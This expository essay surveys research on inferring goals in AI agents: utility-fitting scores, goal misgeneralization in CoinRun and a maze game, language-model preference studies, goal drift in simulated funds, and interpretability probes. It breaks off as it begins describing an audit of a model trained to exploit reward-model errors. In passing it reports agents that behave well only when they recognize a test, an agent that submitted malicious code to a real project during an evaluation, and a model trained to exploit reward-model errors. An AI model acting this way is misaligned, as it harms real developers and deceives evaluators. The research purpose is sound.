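MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n)

Here s is the situation, E is an average over what the agent actually does, and π_β is a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β measures competence. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect maximization. The formula uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions, so an agent that often chooses badly can still get a positive score.

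In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would also score 0.69, because β can be negative.

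MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff, a gusty wind and a target square. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agent always acted optimally, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score stayed higher when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the true one. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. Inferring the agent's goal from the best fit would therefore have given a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimal for.

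The score also depends on which variables the utility function can include. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for some utility function defined on its own actions, which makes it a utility maximizer only in the weak sense discussed earlier. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding actions, but the observer still has to choose which other variables to include. If she omits one the agent is trying to influence, the score may be misleadingly low.

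Neither method can distinguish a maximizer from a feedback controller. If an on-off thermostat always makes the choice that best keeps the room near 20°C, it gets the maximum score for that goal, even though it doesn't compute expected utilities.

### Agents that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is "optimal" for stopping the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects.

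Their example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70 percent of the time and one that goes left gets it 30 percent. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse ended up on the opposite side three times in four, these figures would swap. A mouse that had time to learn this and then started going left would count as an agent with respect to the cheese. As in the earlier examples, a maximizer that hasn't noticed the change will keep its old policy.

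A thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most agents trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy stays fixed after training, whatever its actions do.

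This definition identifies maximizers in the strong sense and excludes simple controllers, however well they resist disturbances. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has a reference value worth knowing. Someone predicting a room's temperature needs the thermostat's setting whether or not the thermostat is an agent. The definition is more useful for locating a goal, because the training process may be adapting to one thing while the policy it produces pursues another. A language model is a special case because, even with fixed weights, it may change what it does when an experimenter tells it in writing that two buttons have swapped functions.

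### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration that a policy can pursue something other than its training reward used small networks in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

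Moving the coin was in effect a disturbance test, because it changed the distance between the coin and the place the agent was heading for. An agent controlling its distance from the coin would have changed course, but this one mostly didn't.

Counting collected coins is a poor way to measure whether an agent seeks the coin, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that ignored the coin and repeatedly chose at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters. Recordings were more informative. In one, the agent, with the coin just behind it, jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

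Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their trained agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin probably influenced it somewhat, even though the agent mainly tended to move right.

This behaviour also fits an agent whose goal is to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But another part of the system, which had learned to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. An observer who took those estimates for the agent's utility function would have predicted that it would stop there.

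Agents learned other proxies in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A third earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

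Langosco and colleagues also applied the formula for agents and devices to simple grid worlds. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading competently for the goal's old location was an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started somewhere else, the probability was 0.07. This distinction matters for any disturbance test, since an agent may fail to oppose a disturbance either because the disturbance doesn't affect its goal or because it has lost the ability to respond.

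Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication of the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous case more generally as one in which almost no training situations distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, but almost all situations after training do.

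Armstrong and colleagues tried to make the agent itself deal with the ambiguity. Their proprietary method used unrewarded images from the new levels to build two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin 65.42 percent of the time. When a person looked at an example of each and picked the right one, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. That choice added a single bit of information that was not available from the training rewards or the new levels.

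### Utilities from stated choices

With a language model, an observer can simply ask. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one of each pair. They presented each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility function. In their model, every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

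Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one 76 percent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The utility of a gamble was also close to the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked the fitted utilities against comparisons they had not used in the fit, so the result does more than describe past choices.

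Their most controversial result concerned the value of lives. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of N lives from a country as

U(N) = a × ln N + b

This curve is very flat, so a moderate preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.5 for two countries, their values of b differ by 1.15, and the variances are again 1. Given equal numbers of lives, the model would choose one country about 79 percent of the time. The exchange rate would be exp(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one.

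In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one of each pair, and they got unequal values too. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. In other experiments, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

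The objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4o has deeply ingrained views about nationality, but it doesn't show that the fitted utilities are meaningless. Someone who doesn't care which of two otherwise identical jobs she gets may still predictably pick the one nearer home, even if she would have been happy to toss a coin. The fitted utilities may describe a habit of this kind, which would matter if a model had to allocate something and could not abstain. A better test would ask the model to choose between saving five American lives and one Japanese life, and include the neutral option. A model that valued lives at the ten-to-one rate would save the one, while a model that valued them equally would save the five. Mazeika's comparisons included unequal numbers but no neutral option, while Khan and colleagues added the option but compared countries rather than numbers.

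Both studies also relied on what models say about imaginary outcomes. The test for the controlled variable has the advantage of using what an agent does when something actually changes.

### Effort and distraction

When a person gives a language model a task, the main question is often how consistently it pursues the stated goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

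(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one task, a model measures blocks with a noisy ruler and then tries to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Its goal-directedness is 0.5 if a randomly chosen pair is 15 cm tall on average, the model builds a 16 cm tower, and its measuring skill would have allowed 17 cm. The researchers estimated the height that the model's skill would allow by testing it on measuring alone.

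Most models scored below 1. Many estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task but much worse when it was part of building something. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. In this test, from spring 2025, the most goal-directed models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model could score below 1 for at least two reasons. It may give little weight to the tower, or it may give weight to both the tower and saving effort, like the people in the tracking experiments. The score measures how far the model pursued the stated goal but doesn't identify what else it was pursuing.

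In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything besides the goal attracted their agent. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected useless keys, but about 97 percent of the language model's moves were optimal, and it nearly always reached the goal.

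### Goal drift

An agent may also drift from its goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, then used emails and news articles to push them toward the other goal without ever telling them to switch. All four models drifted at least a little. When the goal was profit and was stated only briefly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 0 is no drift and 1 is the maximum. When the goal was to minimize emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case.

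Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. These models showed almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters under the same kind of pressure and with an emphatic instruction. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version of this test, which followed a long period with a different temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

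Many of the others made a revealing mistake in that version. They put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues measure drift from the whole portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right holdings − wrong holdings) / total

A model that inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks and adds $10 million a quarter in the right ones will still have a drift score of 0.5 after ten quarters. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift, because the models were instructed to use the whole budget. In control terms, the inherited portfolio was a disturbance, and it showed that the models controlled where new money went but not the composition of the fund. Before the takeover, these two variables had been nearly impossible to tell apart.

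The takeover complicates this interpretation because the new model received both a bad portfolio and a long record of bad decisions, which it may have imitated. Ambiguous instructions also played a part. In a simpler takeover, GPT-5-mini kept to its assigned goal only if the instructions explicitly said that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

*Drift No More?* (2025) finds that a model's divergence from a reference policy during a conversation often settles around some level instead of growing indefinitely, which looks more like feedback. Its equation for the next turn's divergence adds a systematic change, random noise and the effect of reminders to the current divergence, D. If the systematic change is 0.1 − 0.5D per turn, for example, the divergence settles around 0.2, and a reminder that takes off 0.05 every turn lowers that to 0.1. A stable level doesn't show that the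 model is correcting itself toward the goal, because the water in a leaky tank filled at a constant rate also settles at a stable level.

### A test for the controlled variable

*Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organizing machines, says that the test for the controlled variable works the same way for natural and artificial systems. Nobody seems to have published a direct use of the test on a trained agent. In *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, Gulrez and Mansell (2021) instead built a program out of perceptual controllers that played two video games well without any training. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that disturbed trained policies for a simulated running animal, but it measured how predictable the interaction was, not whether the policies held any particular variable steady. Everitt and colleagues included a task in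 which a tower collapses partway through, to see whether the model rebuilds it. The collapse is a disturbance, but the model's instructions already state the goal.

A simple version of the test could use a simulated car. Suppose an agent has learned to follow a car that nearly always travels at 20 metres per second, and that the agent stays 40 metres behind it. The agent may be controlling its speed, its distance from the car in front, or the two-second time gap between them. Or it may just have learned to hold the pedal in one position. If control is perfect, these hypotheses predict the following speeds and distances.

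| Disturbance | Controls speed | Controls distance | Controls time gap | Fixed pedal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | 20 m/s, 40 m | 20 m/s, 40 m | 20 m/s, 40 m | slows down, falls behind |
| Car in front speeds up to 25 m/s | 20 m/s, falls behind | 25 m/s, 40 m | 25 m/s, 50 m | 20 m/s, falls behind |
| Distance sensor reads 10 m too high | 20 m/s, 40 m | 20 m/s, 30 m | 20 m/s, 30 m | 20 m/s, 40 m |

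The headwind shows whether the agent controls anything, the faster car shows which variable it controls, and the altered sensor confirms how it perceives that variable. The other steps are also easy in software. The observer can replay the pedal movements from a calm run to find out how far the wind would push the car if nothing opposed it, and she can block the agent's sensing by feeding it a constant reading.

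A utility maximizer could behave like a controller that keeps a two-second gap behind the car ahead. An agent that wants to travel as far as possible without crashing may also keep a time gap, because a faster car needs more room to stop. If the agent has learned to overtake, opening the next lane would help to distinguish the two. The maximizer would overtake a slower car, while the controller would stay two seconds behind it.

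The main difficulty, which Langosco and colleagues identified, is that a large disturbance may take the agent outside the conditions it was trained in, and a crash would then show only that it had lost its skills. A small disturbance is less likely to do this, but the hypotheses' predictions are closer together. For example, if the car in front speeds up to 21 metres per second, the predicted distances are 40 and 42 metres. The observer can repeat the run until a two-metre difference is unmistakable.

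The investment fund test would suit a language model. Asking a model outright to hold a quantity steady would instead test whether it can follow a reference value that someone gives it. Suppose a model has kept a $100 million fund entirely in low-emission stocks, as instructed, and a merger turns $20 million of them into high-emission ones. A model that controls the fund's composition will sell them, while one that controls only its purchases will keep them. The record contains no bad decisions for the model to imitate, so the test avoids the complication in Menon's experiment. The observer would still have to calculate how the high-emission share changes if nobody sells. If $10 million of new money goes into low-emission stocks each quarter, the share falls from 20 to 10 percent in ten quarters without any sales, so that fall over that period would not be evidence of control.

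### Agents that recognize a test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves as it would outside the test. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only while someone is watching. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could produce the right behaviour whenever that was useful to it.

The opposite problem arises when an agent mistakes the real world for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its written reasoning that the website hosting the project was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the test. AISI said in its first account that it could not yet be certain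 how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

An evaluator could investigate such a case by replaying the scenario, telling the agent that its target is a real person with no part in the test, and checking whether the agent attacks as often as before.

The agent may have cared about the person but doubted the statement that the person was real. A maximizer that gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 100 if the victim is real will attack whenever it thinks the chance that the victim is real is below 10 percent. If the statement raises its estimate from 2 to 8 percent, it will attack just as often as before, and so will an agent that gives the victim no weight. Agents may have good reason to doubt such statements. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when, because of a configuration error,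 it was online.

A drop in the rate of attacks would also be ambiguous. The agent may have held back to avoid harming a real person, or because the statement made it suspect a test. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

Small disturbances may be harder for an agent to recognize as tests than dramatic scenarios. Prices, delays and sensor readings vary all the time in ordinary work, and an experimenter can add slightly to that variation. If an agent couldn't tell the added disturbances from ordinary ones, it could hide a controlled variable only by ceasing to control it altogether, which would mean giving up the goal in practice.

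## Looking inside trained networks for goals

An agent that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour, but it can't easily hide the machinery that produces that behaviour. An investigator can record every signal inside a trained network, alter one and run the network again from the same moment. A utility maximizer in the strong sense should contain predictions of its actions' outcomes, a set of candidate plans and a score for each outcome. A feedback controller should instead contain a sensed signal, a reference value and something that compares the two.

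She can tell these parts from one another by changing them.

| Part she changes | Model it belongs to | What the agent should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effects of actions | Maximizer | Take a different route to the same outcome |
| Scores of outcomes | Maximizer | Pursue a different outcome, by whatever means its predictions favour |
| Reference value | Controller | Hold the same quantity at a new level |
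| Sensed signal | Controller | Hold the quantity at the wrong level |

The parts may be hard to recognize, however. The thermostat with a gain of 50 follows the rule

u = 50 × (20 − p) = 1000 − 50p

A small network could learn to multiply the temperature by −50 and add 1,000. It would behave exactly like the thermostat, but the number 20 wouldn't appear in it. The investigator could divide 1,000 by 50 to get the reference value, but the 1,000 might instead be a constant push, as in the pushed controller. Looking inside can't distinguish the two agents if training has turned both into the same network.

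### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, gets direct feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only by its final output. For example, a program might test thousands of bridge designs and print the best one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, so every decision along the way counts.

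In a selection process, the options and their scores are explicit, so an investigator can point to them. In a control process, the alternatives are what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. Demski notes that a controller need not represent its utility anywhere, so an observer may have to infer it.

He was responding to a definition from AI safety research under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities and scores them by an explicitly represented objective. The definition rightly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in without doing anything. But it also excludes plants, which pursue complicated ends with no visible target inside them, and probably guided missiles, which may track their target with a simple world model but steer by fixed formulas. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game counts,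 but it meets the definition because it chooses each move by searching. So an investigator who finds no search in a network can't conclude that the network has no goal.

Finding a search also does not prove that the agent achieves anything. One reader of the essay pointed out that a search takes place inside a model of the world, so the plans it selects may fail if the model is wrong. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* makes a similar distinction. Someone who weighs an object on a balance only needs the balance to work, while someone who calculates its weight has to understand every part of the calculation. Many feedback controllers likewise work well even if their designer's model of the system is slightly wrong.

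Training complicates matters further because it is a selection process that can search through millions of possible networks and may produce a controller that doesn't search at all.

### A thermostat without a model

Kennaway, who argued that the blue-shooting robot has a goal, has also argued that a controller needs no model of what it controls, no knowledge of the disturbances and no predictions. A thermostat or a cruise control computes its output from a reference value and a reading of the variable it controls. The thermostat doesn't detect the sun shining through the window, and the cruise control doesn't sense the slope of the road. Kennaway defines a model as mathematics whose quantities and relationships correspond to those of the thing modelled. Nothing in the thermostat's rule corresponds to the room's walls, its heater or the weather outside.

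Kennaway supported the argument with a simulated six-legged robot that walks across uneven ground toward food. It runs on 44 proportional controllers. It has no information about the ground ahead, though people who watch it go around a hill tend to think it planned the route. The robot does calculate where its feet are from the angles of its joints, so he grants that it has a limited model of its own body.

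Readers raised three main objections. The first was that the temperature reading is already a model, because it reduces the motion of countless particles to one number. Kennaway answered that a model this trivial leaves out what the controller does. The second was that a controller's tuning contains an implicit model. A gain that suits a heavy van carries some information about vans, and an engineer repairing a faulty controller may have to work out which assumptions about the world its design depends on. Kennaway replied that "implicit" here just means "not", and that the model is in the designer's head. The third was that a controller works only because a designer or evolution has matched it to its surroundings. He agreed, but thought this explained how the controller came to exist, not how it works.

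The second objection has some force, because the thermostat's rule depends on the fact that the heater warms the room. But neither an investigator nor the thermostat could use the rule to find out how quickly the room would cool with a window open. Kennaway's narrow definition is therefore the useful one for an investigator who wants to know whether an agent can weigh up actions it has never taken. She needs to look for something that predicts the effects of those actions, which a well-chosen gain doesn't do.

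### What the regulator theorems prove

A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) seems to contradict Kennaway. They considered a regulator whose responses combine with events in the rest of the system to produce outcomes. They counted regulation as successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so its responses are a function of the system's events. They called such a function a model.

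To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the response with the less likely outcome to the other response would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without making the outcomes less predictable.

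This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Suppose the weather would leave a room at 0, 5 or 10°C, and a regulator can add or remove heat. A regulator that changes the temperature by 20 degrees minus whatever the weather would produce always leaves the room at 20°C. One that uses 3 instead of 20 always leaves it at 3°C. The room's temperature has zero entropy in both cases, so both regulators are optimal. If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, a regulator that ignores the weather is also optimal, and its constant response counts as a model of the weather.

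The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, calls the claim that a good regulator must model its system "simply false" if modeling means what people usually mean by it, such as reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem by requiring the regulator to pass its observations through a narrow channel before it learns which of many tasks it will face. The most compact message that keeps everything it might need for those tasks is then a description of the system's likely state.

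Conant and Ashby also had a different kind of regulator in mind from Kennaway's. They regarded control by error as primitive, because the error has to occur before the controller can react to it. A cow's brain has a controller of this kind, which makes the cow generate heat when its blood cools. But the cow usually senses cold air at its skin first and starts generating heat before its blood temperature drops. Most of their paper concerns this second kind of regulation, in which the regulator senses the cause of a disturbance directly.

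Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, but it changes what having a model means. An agent counts as a good regulator if there is at least one set of joint states that the agent and its surroundings never leave, and in which the goal is always met. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states that can accompany it in that set. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses.

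A thermostat might turn its heater on when the room falls to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C, in a room whose temperature changes one degree at a time. The room is then at 19 or 20 while the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 while it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21, though these beliefs, while correct, are of little use.

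Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective who rules out suspects one at a time has a far richer model. Virgo and colleagues emphasize that the observer chooses the interpretation, which makes their theorem compatible with Kennaway's view of what is physically in the thermostat.

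### A model of the disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is a firmer result from control theory. If a controller eliminates all error in the long run, even after small changes in the system's properties, it must use feedback and contain a model of how the disturbances and reference signals change over time. Wonham (2018) asserted the principle for a very general class of systems.

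The simplest copy is a running total. Suppose a controller changes its heating at a rate of k times the error:

du/dt = k × e

When the error is zero, the heating stays where it is, so the controller can cancel any constant disturbance. In this sense, the running total is a model of a constant disturbance. If the weather warms by 2 degrees an hour, the heating has to fall by 2 degrees an hour, which requires a constant error. With k at 4 per hour, the room stays half a degree too warm. A second running total, which adds up the first, would remove that error. To cancel a daily cycle, the controller would need a part that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours.

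None of these parts predicts what would happen if the agent did something else, so a controller that satisfies the principle may still be unable to plan. The principle doesn't apply to a proportional thermostat, which tolerates some error, but it does apply to controllers that keep a running total, including many cruise controls. Kennaway says these controllers have no models either, so on this point he and the control theorists disagree mostly about what the word "model" means.

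The more general versions of the principle rely on strong assumptions, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spell out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. One is that the controller runs without using its input once the system is on target, which isn't true of a controller that has to keep correcting for noise. Another, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify, is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They also point out that the resulting "model" is a correspondence that a designer can draw between two systems, not necessarily a component of either.

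### Agents that can pursue many goals

The case for a world model is much stronger for an agent that can carry out many different instructions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

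√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500.

The proof relies on offering the agent a bet. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of pushes, and the agent can satisfy its instructions either by pushing ten times and opening the door at most r times, or by pushing ten times and opening it more than r times. Its actions reveal which one it is trying for. If r is 6, opening the door more than six times has a 65 percent chance, so a good agent tries for that. If r is 7, opening it at most seven times has a 62 percent chance, so the agent switches. Someone who has never touched the door can infer from the switch that it opens about seven times in ten.

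Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They were accurate on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

They also prove that the result doesn't hold for an agent that only has to bring about the right state immediately after its next action. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its choices give no usable bound on the probabilities. This helps reconcile the theorem with Kennaway's argument. A thermostat's owner can give it many goals by turning the dial, but each goal is a single temperature, so the owner can't tell it to reach 25 degrees, then 15, and then 25 again. The thermostat responds only to the current error.

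The theorem covers environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments that the agent can observe only partly, and to agents that can handle a narrower range of goals.

The theorem's main limitation for goal inference is that it works in the other direction. Richens and colleagues have to know the agent's goal before they can infer a model of the environment from its behaviour. The theorem also guarantees only that the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, and they say explicitly that they have not shown the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, but an investigator who looked inside it would find no predictions, search or scores. To learn how an agent works, she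 has to experiment on its internals.

### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a version trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region of that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere and the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time.

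Three distances predicted the network's choice with 82 percent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese. This is weak evidence against planning, because an agent that planned its route would care about the number of steps rather than distance through walls. The evidence is weak because leaving that distance out lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in several similar networks it had no effect.

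Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of the channels, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

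Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768 by setting a single point in one channel to a high value. This often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The control was only partial, and it worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner. They measured success by averaging the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. On mid-sized mazes, the average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. The probability of following the whole path is much lower, because ten moves in a row with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of less than 3 percent. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find.

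The effect was weaker in a broader check across all squares of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 other channels changed them by 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The 11 channels therefore affect behaviour more than most, but apparently not only by representing the cheese's position.

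### A reference or a perception?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. In control terms, it isn't obvious whether their edit changed the network's goal (the reference value, r) or what it sensed (p). The error is r − p, so raising r has the same effect on an agent's actions as lowering p by the same amount.

On a 5°C day, the thermostat with a gain of 50 warms the room from 19.7 to 24.6°C if someone turns the dial from 20 to 25. It does the same if the dial stays at 20 but someone makes the sensor read 5 degrees too low. The heater's output is also the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the investigator needs something else that uses the same sensor, such as a display. The display would show 24.6 in the first case and 19.6 in the second.

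The same idea would work in the maze. Before the edit, the researchers could train the network on a second task, such as signalling which half of the maze contains the cheese. The signal should change along with the route if the edit changes where the network represents the cheese, but stay correct if the edit changes only the destination. A stronger test would be to train the network to avoid cheese and then repeat the edit. The network would then avoid the edited square if it represented cheese there, but would still go there if the edit had changed only its destination.

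The existing evidence points toward perception. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and in most of their examples it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. This makes sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese, since the cheese was already visible, but would be odd if it represented how strongly the network was drawn to cheese. Subtracting the vector in other mazes worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

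Both labels may still be correct, at different levels. For Powers's pointing soldier, the helicopter's position was a perception that one controller used to set another's reference value. The cheese channels could similarly carry a perception that later layers use as a destination. In that case, the editing experiments show where the network represents its target, but not what makes it approach the target instead of avoiding it.

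### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a better place to look for planning than a maze. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so an agent that only reduces the distance between each box and its target will often get stuck.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Its network has a memory and processes the board several times before each move. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained simple linear probes to read from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings for all the squares formed a route for the agent and routes for the boxes, well before the agent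 made the moves.

Such a correlation could be a by-product, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activity to represent a different route and found they could steer the agent onto it. The plans improved when the network had extra processing time before moving, and the network began to benefit from this time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared. They compare the process to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

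This is much closer to what the maximizer model predicts than anything in the maze network. The agent represents future events, revises those representations and acts on them. However, the intervention replaced a plan, not the standard by which the agent judges plans. If an investigator could find that standard and alter it so that the agent wanted the boxes somewhere else, the agent should work out new routes by itself. The Sokoban experiments are therefore good evidence of planning but much weaker evidence of an explicit utility function. A defender of feedback control could also treat the plan as a series of reference values that a lower system follows, though that would not explain the planning itself.

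### Audits for hidden objectives

A language model's goal is probably more abstract than a place on a map. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a model. They first trained the model on documents describing errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors.

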